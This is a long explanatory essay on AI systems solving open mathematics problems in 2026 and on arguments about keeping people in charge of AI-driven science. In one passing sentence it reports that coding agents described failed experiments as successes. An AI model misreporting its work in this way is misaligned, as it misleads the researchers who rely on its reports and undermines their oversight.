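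People can also influence companies by choosing where to work. Amodei says that when recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a researcher who moves publicly between rivals may change more than one who leaves the industry. This method works only for practices companies are willing to compete on, and it doesn't slow the competition that worries Bengio and Coxon.

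This influence depends on companies needing their researchers. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many of them already value the agents more than many of their colleagues. Agents can now do most of the work of a monitoring engineer who resigns. Researchers who still supply the central ideas have much more to withhold, though one of them told the company that he or she had "no confidence" that people would keep that advantage over agents for long.

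## June to December 2026: AI discovery in mathematics

Mathematicians began to lose that advantage sooner than most scientists, largely because a computer can check their work. In a language such as Lean, a person or a model writes a proof as code, and a program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. Developers can therefore reward a model for each proof that passes, and let it work unsupervised on unsolved problems. By the autumn of 2026 they had set models to work this way on thousands of open problems, while mathematicians argued about what they wanted from AI.

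### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians set out a common position before most of the famous results appeared. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University in the Netherlands, and a working group of 16 spent the next eight months writing a text. On 2 June, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published it as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They name five values of mathematical research and a threat to each.

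| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and show why a result is true | Models produce plausible but faulty arguments that reviewers struggle to tell from proofs |
| Particular authors take credit for a result and answer for its correctness | Models draw on published work without citing it |
| Anyone can in principle check an argument without private knowledge or equipment | Careers may come to depend on AI tools that some mathematicians cannot get or do not want to use |
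| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before specialists can evaluate them |
| Mathematicians build up understanding and judgement, and choose their own questions | Questions that suit AI may take priority over deeper ones, and the field may permanently lose understanding |

The working group asks mathematicians to disclose the AI tools they use, find and credit the work a model has drawn on, and take sole responsibility for correctness. It says that only people may be authors, and that mathematicians should consider whether a smaller or non-commercial tool would do, even if it takes longer. It says professional bodies and funders should insist on peer review and support public laboratories that do not depend on industry money. They might also require a human description of the central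 argument in any proof that AI produces. The group wants governments to protect authors' rights, regulate the AI industry, pay for public computing, and consult mathematicians instead of relying on press releases.

The group asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards it expects of any colleague and to let employees criticise corporate policy. This is the request it has the least power to enforce, because, as Alper and colleagues admit, mathematicians have a recognised voice in universities and public policy but none in corporate decisions. A journal can reject a paper that has no human author, but the company can still post it on its own website.

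The declaration also assumes that mathematicians can choose whether and how to adopt AI. They can in their own research, but they have much less choice about what happens to their field's open problems, which anyone with a good enough model can try to solve.

Within two months the text had become "something of a consensus among mathematicians", according to Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*. Michael Harris, who writes the blog, belonged to the working group, but more than 2,600 people also signed the text. Harris was writing after the International Congress of Mathematicians, which met in Philadelphia in July. A reporter for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* interviewed more than 20 people at the congress and found many of them optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least for the near future.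 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and was about to join OpenAI's safety team, was not optimistic. He expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at professional mathematics very soon.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In August OpenAI published solutions to ten major open problems. Finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 in computing at list prices, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI spent far more on the result it announced on 8 September.

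The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air, water and blood move. For a fluid of constant density they can take the form

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0,

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of the fluid, and the second equation rules out compression. Nobody knew whether motion that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether the speed at some point can grow without limit in a finite time.

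In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. It accepts a proof of any one of four statements. A and B state that a fluid's motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts, while C and D state that it can break down when a smooth force acts. OpenAI's system proved C and D by constructing a vortex that narrows and stretches as it spins faster, so that its speed becomes infinite while its energy stays finite. This settles the problem as the institute posed it, but leaves open whether the motion can break down with no force acting on the fluid.

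OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run in some detail. On 1 September the company's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones, assigning different groups to different versions of each problem. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this solution, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. They also switched to a newer version of the model partway through.

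The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text). A second model took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is more than the prize. The company said it did not intend to claim the prize.

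The agents did the mathematics, but people chose the problem, judged when it had become the most promising one, and decided which ideas to share. This division of work is closer to level 3 than to level 5 on King's scale of autonomy.

### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge announced closely related results twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, according to Quanta Magazine. Although Alpöge works for Anthropic, the two described their collaboration as purely personal. With a great deal of help from several companies' models, they proved that a fluid without viscosity can break down under a smooth force. They started from the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing such breakdowns with rougher forces.

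Buckmaster and Alpöge had their result on 15 August, and rumours about it spread. When OpenAI told Buckmaster that it had solved the version of Navier–Stokes with a force, he was alarmed, because almost nobody else he knew of was taking that route. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that he called the word "forced" a "bright red flag". He had also put drafts of the work into Codex throughout the project. He said he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used them and was not accusing anyone.

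OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. It agreed that the rumours had prompted its effort, and it recognised the pair's priority on the forced problem without viscosity. It also wrote that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

The choice of route is weak evidence of copying. Statements C and D are in the official description of the problem, and OpenAI says it assigned agents to all four statements. Its result for fluids without viscosity also differed from the pair's because it needed no outside force. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. But nobody outside the company can check what its training data contained, so the suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss.

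The race made the papers worse. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks making their model's proofs readable, but they published early, and Buckmaster apologised for a write-up he called "AI slop". OpenAI's paper ran to 166 pages and contained little of the explanation mathematicians normally give, according to the Hindustan Times article *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

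Mathematicians have also become more secretive. Jim Portegies, who convened the Leiden group, had already told Scientific American, when discussing AI proofs, that "we retreat behind closed doors because there is now a lot of commercial interest". In November Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, after working on it for almost 12 years. He had avoided AI partly for fear that a model might reuse his ideas without credit, according to his former supervisor in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

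### Problems as a proxy for understanding

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a joint declaration. One of them, Terence Tao, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed it.

The medallists argue that solving problems was always a proxy for the real aim of mathematics, which is understanding. A famous problem usually stayed open because existing ideas were not enough to solve it, so anyone who solved it had probably found a new idea. The profession could therefore award prizes and jobs for solutions even though it wanted ideas. The proxy worked because people could not easily produce a solution without the understanding, but a company with a powerful model can. The faster it produces solutions, the weaker the evidence each one provides of new understanding.

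The declaration also argues that the race could do lasting damage. After a person solves a famous problem, others study the proof, simplify it and give talks about it, until a graduate student can learn it from a textbook. A company that announces a result and moves on to the next leaves this work to volunteers. Supervisors also choose problems partly to develop a student's skills. A rushed paper leaves out the earlier work that made it possible.

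The last complaint had just partly come true, because the rush over Navier–Stokes had left mathematicians with papers they could hardly read. The other complaints are predictions. A student can still learn from a problem that AI has solved, but she can no longer make her name by solving it, and few people will spend three years on a problem without that hope. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that good conjectures are a limited resource. Mathematicians think of new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so a field that settles them without the struggle may run short. Nobody yet knows whether models, or people reading their proofs, will supply enough new ones.

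The medallists think AI could deepen and speed up mathematical study. They say that whether it benefits or harms the field will depend largely on who controls it.

### Three answers to the medallists

On 18 September the website Proofs and Prompts published *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The first is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they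 have not digested, and Nguyen sees no reason to treat a machine's verified proof differently.

Nguyen goes further and calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He argues that finding one's longitude was once a great scientific problem, but nobody misses the skill now that satellites do it. He would also consider it a discovery if celebrated problems turned out to be easy for machines.

His examples support him less than he thinks. Mathematicians were uneasy about the classification because so few people understood it, and some have spent decades writing a simpler proof before those people die. The satellite comparison works for sailors, who only want to know where they are, and for engineers who need a theorem, but not for mathematicians who want to know why the theorem is true.

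The second reply came from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who accepts the medallists' principle but is dissatisfied with almost everything else. He finds it naive to complain that companies have different goals from mathematicians, and points out that Tao spent years encouraging colleagues to work with AI. He mainly criticizes the profession. Universities have long counted papers and hired by publication list, so he thinks mathematicians can hardly blame machines for excelling at what their own institutions reward. In his view, the twenty-five medallists missed a chance to call for a change in what mathematicians reward. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proofs while the rest of mathematics stays beyond it.

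A proposal of the kind Doğan wanted appeared on Tao's blog the next day. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate the rest of it*, suggested giving academic credit for new "motivated explanations", roughly those that make each step seem natural to try. Grant Sanderson is known for his videos explaining mathematics, so the proposal would reward his own kind of work. It would also make explaining a machine's proof a way to build a career, which the medallists fear is missing. But explanation would then become the proxy, and it too would fail if models learned to explain as well as they prove.

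Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, published *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026). He agrees that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. As a boy of about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two *n*th powers of positive whole numbers add up to another *n*th power when *n* is greater than 2. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and noticed a regular pattern. He never got near a proof, but he understood the topic much better when he met it later.

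Gowers's main objection is to the claim that problems are only a means to an end. In an essay from 25 years earlier, he had described a spectrum of mathematicians, ranging from those who solve problems in order to gain understanding to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He thinks the declaration implies that a large number of mathematicians, including him, have the wrong temperament. He says that OpenAI gives him free early access to its models but has never paid him. He also says that its success has removed a main purpose of his research group, which was trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it.

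If Gowers is right about his colleagues, AI threatens mathematicians who want to understand differently from those who love solving problems. The first group can still work on understanding a machine's proof. Peter Scholze, one of the 25, is close to this group. He said in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that the goal of research is human understanding, and that he thinks about his own mathematics without AI. For the second group, a machine's solution ends the activity they love. The declaration therefore offers them less comfort, although they may lose more.

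### Hundreds of solutions in a season

In September OpenAI helped to assemble an independent advisory group of nine mathematicians, including Gowers. The group's recommendations included a request to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. On 6 October, while the argument was still going on, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and said it had drawn on the group's advice in deciding how to publish them. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, wrote in *Slopocalypse* that OpenAI had ignored the recommendations, and complained that nobody had even put the papers into a usable order.

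The manuscripts covered 372 long-standing problems out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had tried, a success rate of about 9%. Solutions took roughly three hours of reasoning on average, mostly from a single prompt. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), only 127 of the solutions came with code for checking the proof, and OpenAI did not say which problems its agents had failed to solve. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and revised 14 more, as Grossman (2026) reports in *Mathslopapocalypse*. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs, Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. They had therefore skipped the automatic checking that let the company work at this speed.

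Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable proof, because his attempt at one had passed 250,000 pages and he considered it a travesty, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. Defector reports that the code soon shrank to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000. Several groups checked the code independently. Part of that work needs people, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the code, and somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

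Alpöge directed Claude towards the ideas that produced the proof, though he said Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that he did not fully understand. James Maynard, a Fields medallist who had signed the September declaration, thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it.

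*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the most careful count of such results, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most resolved in any one year was four.

Among the top 300 problems in the same count, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had obtained over the past decade. This is evidence against a popular explanation for AI's successes, that they were mostly counterexamples and therefore easier to obtain. A counterexample may need only a clever search, whereas a proof that something always holds usually needs an argument covering every case. Gowers had observed in August that nearly all the most celebrated AI results were counterexamples, as The Next Web's *The AI maths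 breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reported, although he added that models could prove difficult statements too.

These figures show that AI can solve the problems mathematicians care about most. They do not address the medallists' complaint, because they count solved problems, which are only a proxy. Mentions also measure fame, and a famous problem may matter less to the field than an obscure one that other work depends on.

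In late November, Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. These contributions ranged from a corrected paragraph to a complete proof. The Leiden group had asked for such disclosure, so the share reflects how many mathematicians follow that advice as well as how many use AI.

### One paper, or seven hundred

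The day before OpenAI's October release, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a paper that also began with a proof by an unreleased model, in this case Anthropic's. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026) concerns two basic problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The paper lowers it to 1.9992. It also lowers the exponent for the second problem, finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, from 3 to 2.9995.

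The practical gain is tiny. For a million numbers, *n*² is only about 1% larger than *n* to the power 1.9992. The paper matters because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems could not be solved faster either, and those arguments no longer support that conclusion.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who specialize in such algorithms, simplified the model's proof and strengthened its result. Readers now have a shorter argument and two people who can answer questions about it. Although AI found the proof, the last stage of the work was a human-led collaboration.

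Whether mathematicians could treat hundreds of results this way depends on how many people are available. If each of OpenAI's 372 problems needed two specialists for a month, the total would be 62 person-years of work, which is little for a profession of many thousands. But specialists are unevenly spread across fields. Grossman once asked a mathematician in an obscure speciality how many people could understand her work, and she answered, "Maybe 20 or 30". If a company solved ten problems in such a field at once, they could occupy everyone in it for most of a month. OpenAI promised to fund conferences on its results, which would help, but a company could also release results only as fast as specialists can absorb them.

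### Who gets the credit

OpenAI signs mathematical papers as a company, while Anthropic has listed Claude as the author. Some results from Anthropic's models do not follow this practice because people outside the company, or employees acting on their own, also publish them.

| Result | Who signed it | What the people did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (October) | The company, without named individuals | Chose the problems and wrote the prompts |
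| 3SUM and shortest paths (October) | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | Simplified and strengthened a model's proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge, who shares the credit with Claude | Chose which ideas to pursue |
| Valiant's conjecture (November) | Claude | Worked for the company that published it |

The last of these, a 1979 conjecture about which polynomials are hard to compute, came with about 73,000 lines of Lean code, according to The Random Archivist's *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*.

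A name on a paper credits someone for the work and identifies who must correct it. When people did the work, one name served both purposes. Listing Claude shows where the proof came from, but Claude cannot lose a job or a reputation if the proof is wrong. OpenAI's signature identifies a company that has a reputation to lose and can be held responsible, but it conceals which people contributed, so a reader who finds a gap has no particular person to ask. Neither practice by itself credits mathematicians such as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose ideas a model may have learned from.

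The Leiden rule that only people can be authors makes clear who is responsible for a paper. But it doesn't stop a mathematician from publishing a model's proof under her own name and collecting a prize for it. The rule works only with full disclosure, as in the 3SUM paper, whose human authors take responsibility for the result and credit the model with the original proof. Hiring committees would then have to read the disclosure as well as the list of authors.

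Buckmaster's account of his talks with OpenAI shows how easily authorship can become something to bargain over. He said that the company's representatives proposed that he alone write up its Navier–Stokes proof, with an acknowledgement of the model, and that one of them wanted Alpöge left out because he works for Anthropic. Buckmaster declined. OpenAI has denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American. Its own account mentions an offer of a simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority.

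### What carries over to the laboratory

OpenAI's October method is hard to copy in biology, which has no equivalent of Lean and where laboratory tests are slow and expensive. OpenAI could afford to fail on more than 3,600 problems because each attempt was cheap. If a laboratory test costs $50,000, testing 4,000 ideas would cost $200 million, or about $540,000 per success at OpenAI's success rate. Laboratories will need a person or an AI system to choose well which ideas to test.

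Explanations are also more useful as a safeguard in biology than in mathematics. A mathematician who asks why a Lean-verified proof works wants to learn something and doesn't doubt the result. A biologist who asks why a drug should work may discover that it won't, just as people who repeated Robin's analysis discovered that its result was exaggerated. Having people describe the central argument behind an AI result, as the Leiden group suggests for proofs, would therefore prevent more errors in biology.

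The medallists' central argument is harder to apply to medicine, where a cure is the goal itself rather than a proxy for it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and patients were right to take it. Nguyen's remark that understanding is a luxury is much more convincing here, provided that trials have shown the treatment to be safe and effective. Doctors also don't need to leave diseases unsolved so that students can learn from them.

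A mathematician who spends a year making a theorem readable before announcing it usually harms nobody, while delaying an effective drug by a year can kill people. But some mathematics affects patients too. A mathematician writing in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) gives the example of compressed sensing, a method from the mid-2000s that lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. It spared many patients half an hour inside a noisy tube and many children sedation. He believes that AI alone could not have invented it, because the inventors had to know which question to ask. The autumn's results don't settle whether he is right, since people had posed nearly all of the problems in advance.

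The law has gone further than mathematicians in settling who gets credit for a discovery. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), an American appeals court held that only a human can be named as the inventor on a patent. A company whose AI system finds a drug molecule without a significant human contribution may therefore be unable to patent it, which gives the company a commercial reason to keep scientists involved or to exaggerate what they did.

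## October 2026: whether people should lead research that AI does better

A company that keeps scientists on a project only to secure a patent doesn't need them to understand the result. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett asked whether scientists who rely on AI still understand their results. They warned of a science in which "we produce more but understand less" without noticing.

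They described three illusions. In the first, which they call an illusion of explanatory depth, a scientist may believe she understands a phenomenon because her model predicts it with 97% accuracy. In experiments, people who heard that scientists understood a phenomenon felt they understood it better themselves, though they had learned nothing about how it works. Scientists may also believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are only exploring those that suit AI. Something similar happened in social science when online studies became popular and researchers turned from observing behaviour to asking people about it, which is easier online. Finally, scientists may consider AI objective although it reflects the viewpoints of its developers and training data.

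Messeri and Crockett expected these risks to persist as models improved, and thought that more human-like models might make them worse. They are probably right about explanatory depth, because someone can have a perfect prediction and still not understand the cause. The other two illusions depend more on how developers build the systems. If an AI could test any hypothesis, for example, scientists wouldn't overlook hypotheses because the AI couldn't test them. Also, a scientist who knows that she doesn't understand a reliable model isn't under an illusion, so the warning doesn't explain why she needs to understand it.

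### Arguments that expire

Many other arguments for human leadership depend on the faults of current AI. For example, people caught Robin's exaggerated result and caught coding agents reporting failed experiments as successes. These faults are good reasons to supervise such systems, but the reasons weaken as the systems improve.

King illustrates the problem with chess. After the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. The person contributes strategy and the program calculates. As programs improved, human contributions that had once helped could become useless or harmful. King expects the same in science. Anyone who defends the role of scientists by naming a task they still do better than AI must give up that defence once AI does the task better.

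In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) looked for a reason to keep people involved in science that would still hold in that situation. Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist, and Aydin Mohseni, a philosopher, both work at Carnegie Mellon University. They assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, but not that it shares human values. In their thought experiment, an oracle answers any question correctly but gives no reasons. They argue that people should use its vaccines, but that if nobody could explain why a vaccine works, or carry on without the oracle, the world would have lost something that science exists to provide.

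### What people would still need to understand

Heidari and Mohseni consider "durable collective human understanding" an indispensable aim of science. They define it as a community's shared grasp of how and why the world works, which people show through their ability to explain, predict and contest claims about it. The understanding is collective because people must hold it between them, though no one person has to grasp everything. It is durable because each generation passes the ability on to the next. Human ends and values determine which understanding is worth pursuing.

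Understanding in this sense requires that people can follow an explanation, can challenge a claim and reject it if necessary, and keep the skills to work without any particular AI system. Heidari and Mohseni think relying on AI threatens the last two abilities most, since people can often follow an AI's result once they have it.

They give three reasons for preserving such understanding. The intrinsic reason is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. The instrumental reason is that people who understand a system can foresee, diagnose and correct its failures. The third reason is collective self-determination. A society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they cannot contest what they do not understand.

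The instrumental reason should persuade even someone with no interest in science, but it too can stop applying. Heidari and Mohseni accept that it would carry less weight if people could independently confirm that AI was reliable and pursued human ends. The intrinsic reason would still apply, but it doesn't establish how much understanding is worth, and a patient may care far more about a cure than about how it works. Self-determination is harder to dismiss, though it doesn't require everyone to understand everything. Citizens can set energy policy without knowing reactor physics, as long as some people can tell them when the engineers are wrong.

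### One drug, from first question to training

Heidari and Mohseni derive a two-part test from this principle. The first part, on understanding, allows researchers to hand a task to AI only if people in their field could still explain, defend and challenge the results without AI's help, and would not lose the skills this takes. The second part, on direction, requires that accountable people decide which questions matter and what the findings mean, with institutions and affected communities setting the goals of research and researchers directing the scientific process.

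Suppose an AI system finds a drug for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. The test would divide the work within each phase.

| Phase | What AI may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Suggest mechanisms to attack and thousands of molecules | Make the disease a priority; a named researcher chooses what to pursue and gives reasons |
| Choosing the method | Propose and criticise experiments | Understand the chosen experiment well enough to judge whether it fits |
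| Investigation | Screen molecules and do other work that teaches people little | Keep the work on which their understanding depends |
| Validation | Repeat the analysis, and find and fix errors | Understand any correction that changes the result |
| Interpretation | Offer other readings of the data | Decide what the results mean; a named author answers for each conclusion |
| Writing | Polish and extend the argument | Work out the argument first, and be able to defend every claim |
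| Evaluation by others | Check statistics, code and references, and replicate the study | A named reviewer judges the central argument |
| Training | Help with tasks that a trainee has mastered | Trainees practise the core skills without AI until supervisors judge them competent |

AI can take the largest role in validation, because confirming a result doesn't by itself produce new understanding. In investigation, how much AI should do depends on what people learn from the work. A biologist may learn very little from screening 4,000 molecules, but a great deal about the disease from finding out why the best one damages liver cells.

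Heidari and Mohseni call these recommendations defaults and expect each field to adapt them. They recognise that nobody can observe whether a researcher chose a molecule or just accepted the one AI ranked first. They therefore rely on existing checks, such as talks, examinations and replies to reviewers, in which the researcher has to defend the choice without AI.

But if AI is the better scientist, the researcher's authority to reject a proposal is hard to defend when the two disagree about which molecule will work, because the AI will usually be right and overruling it will usually make the result worse. King argues that a scientist should not override a well-tested machine conclusion merely because it conflicts with intuition, and would give the most weight to whoever has proved most reliable. Heidari and Mohseni want people to set the standards for judging proposals and to make any overrides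 openly, but don't ask them to ignore better proposals. That is reasonable for questions that depend on values, such as whether to accept more side effects in exchange for a longer life, but it gives the researcher much less reason to overrule AI about how a molecule binds to a protein.

Training may be the hardest part to protect. In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, compares AI-driven research with the replacement of craft workshops by factories. He notes that a scientist trained in her twenties may still be producing knowledge and teaching 30 years later, while computer hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years, so its owners have to use it intensively to recover its cost. If AI does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university may sensibly hire fewer students, and later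 find that too few people can correct the AI. This argument gets stronger as AI improves, unlike arguments based on AI's faults.

Heidari and Mohseni propose that universities reward mentoring and have doctoral students perform analyses live in examinations. Their proposals can influence universities, journals and public funders, but a company with its own laboratory can ignore them.

Heidari and Mohseni's test also applies to their own paper. Heidari discloses that she wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI. Anthropic's model Claude then suggested the wording of the definition and the two-part test, which she adopted with minor changes, and identified four of the main objections. The test permits Claude's help if they can defend the argument without it, which readers can find out only by questioning them.

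### Results that nobody can explain yet

AI may confirm results faster than people can understand them, so Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A verified finding is a claim that researchers have checked by methods their field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. An understood finding is a verified finding that people in the field can also explain, defend and contest.

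*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes an AI system that designed detectors for gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that violent events such as star collisions produce. Hundreds of researchers had worked on such detectors for 20 to 30 years, but the system found more than a dozen designs that should in theory be more sensitive. Krenn, a physicist, and his colleagues could confirm this by calculation, but after half a year of analysis they still didn't know why the designs worked.

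Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for such findings:

- A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any person can explain it.
- An argument that relies on an unexplained finding says so.
- Funders and universities treat explaining a finding as research in its own right.
- Researchers first explain the findings whose failure would do the most damage, those that many others depend on, and those that affect what society chooses to pursue.

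Heidari and Mohseni suggest using the gap between verified and understood findings as one indicator of a field's dependence on AI. This gap can widen even as people understand more. Suppose scientists in a field used to make and understand 100 discoveries a year, and AI now verifies 1,000 a year, of which people understand 150. The share they understand has fallen from 100% to 15%, but they understand 50% more discoveries each year than before. How dangerous the gap is depends on what the other 850 discoveries are and who relies on them.

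AI can also help close the gap. In 2021 Krenn's group introduced Theseus, a program that designs quantum experiments and draws them as simplified graphs. Physicists could often see at once why a design worked and apply the idea elsewhere. Krenn and Champion now want a "Teacher AI" that explains discoveries, answers questions and sets exercises. King adds a test of such teaching that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988. An explanation succeeds if people who receive it perform better than people who study only the data. In a 2018 experiment, participants could not reliably infer a rule from examples but could apply it to new cases once they had a program's definition of it.

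Under these rules, doctors could prescribe the imaginary drug, labelled as not yet understood, as soon as trials showed that it worked. This requires no exception to the test, but Heidari and Mohseni do allow one when the research itself cannot wait for people, for example when AI would save many lives by carrying out and interpreting all the experiments alone. They set four conditions: the stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide democratically, researchers must disclose the decision, and explaining the results must get priority afterwards. People still direct the goals throughout.

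The conditions are sensible but leave a lot open. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people every year, so it could permanently count as exceptional, and so could cancer. If every major disease qualified, the exception would cover most of medicine. A democratic decision also takes time, and an emergency leaves little. A parliament could avoid the delay by agreeing beforehand which kinds of emergency qualify, but it would then have to decide whether diseases like tuberculosis and cancer do.

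### What science could gain from autonomy

The case for autonomous science begins with the limits of human scientists. They can read only a small part of the literature and consider only a few hypotheses at once, and they may defend a theory because they have built a career on it. According to Jeannot, the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported in February 2026 that Claude had solved within hours a problem Knuth had worked on for several weeks.

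Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, argue that AI can help science more by examining more possible explanations than by working faster. Fields such as cosmology and genetics have so many possible explanations that scientists use intuition to pick a few promising ones and leave most of the rest unexamined. AI could compare far more of them with the data and propose experiments to choose between the best. In one demonstration, their system Denario identified hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of a mathematical defect.

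King goes further. Even a yeast cell contains thousands of interacting genes, proteins and other molecules, and no person can keep all these interactions in mind. Thousands of AI scientists could each investigate one part of the cell while others combined the results. AI scientists could also choose experiments efficiently. One system, BATCHIE, selected tests of drug combinations involving 206 drugs and 16 cell lines, and made useful predictions after about 4% of the possible experiments. King believes that only AI can make science productive enough to deal with climate change, drug-resistant infections and future pandemics, but he offers little support for this claim.

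Together these points make a strong argument. If some diseases are too complicated for anyone to understand, research that moves only as fast as people can follow might never cure them. Requiring human approval at every step could also slow the work without making it more reliable, as King points out. Small delays at each step add up, because each discovery can help with the next.

Laboratory capacity would limit these gains. King warns that a million AI agents producing hypotheses could create a queue for testing instead of speeding up science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

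None of these supporters wants to remove people altogether. Jimenez and colleagues favour collaboration and want people to decide which possibilities matter. Krenn and Champion expect people to remain "strategic leaders", and King leaves the choice of goals to society. They largely agree with Heidari and Mohseni about who should direct research. They disagree mostly about how much of the work people have to follow and how long to wait for them.

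### What three years are worth

Heidari and Mohseni's first objection to their own view is that waiting could lead to deaths. For example, if the imaginary disease killed 100,000 people a year, a complete cure that reached everyone three years sooner would save 300,000 lives.

Suppose AI working alone finds such a cure, a pill that 40 million people take as a precaution. The pill passes its trials, but there is a 5% chance that it has a slow side effect that will kill one in 20 of the people who take it, or two million, before anyone notices. If *p* is the chance of this harm and *H* is the number of deaths it would cause, the expected number of deaths is

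*p* × *H* = 0.05 × 2,000,000 = 100,000.

Suppose also that scientists could explain how the pill works in three years, and would discover any such danger in the process. Using the pill immediately saves 300,000 people from the disease and kills 100,000 on average, a net gain of 200,000 lives over waiting. The two choices are equally good when *p* × *H* is 300,000.

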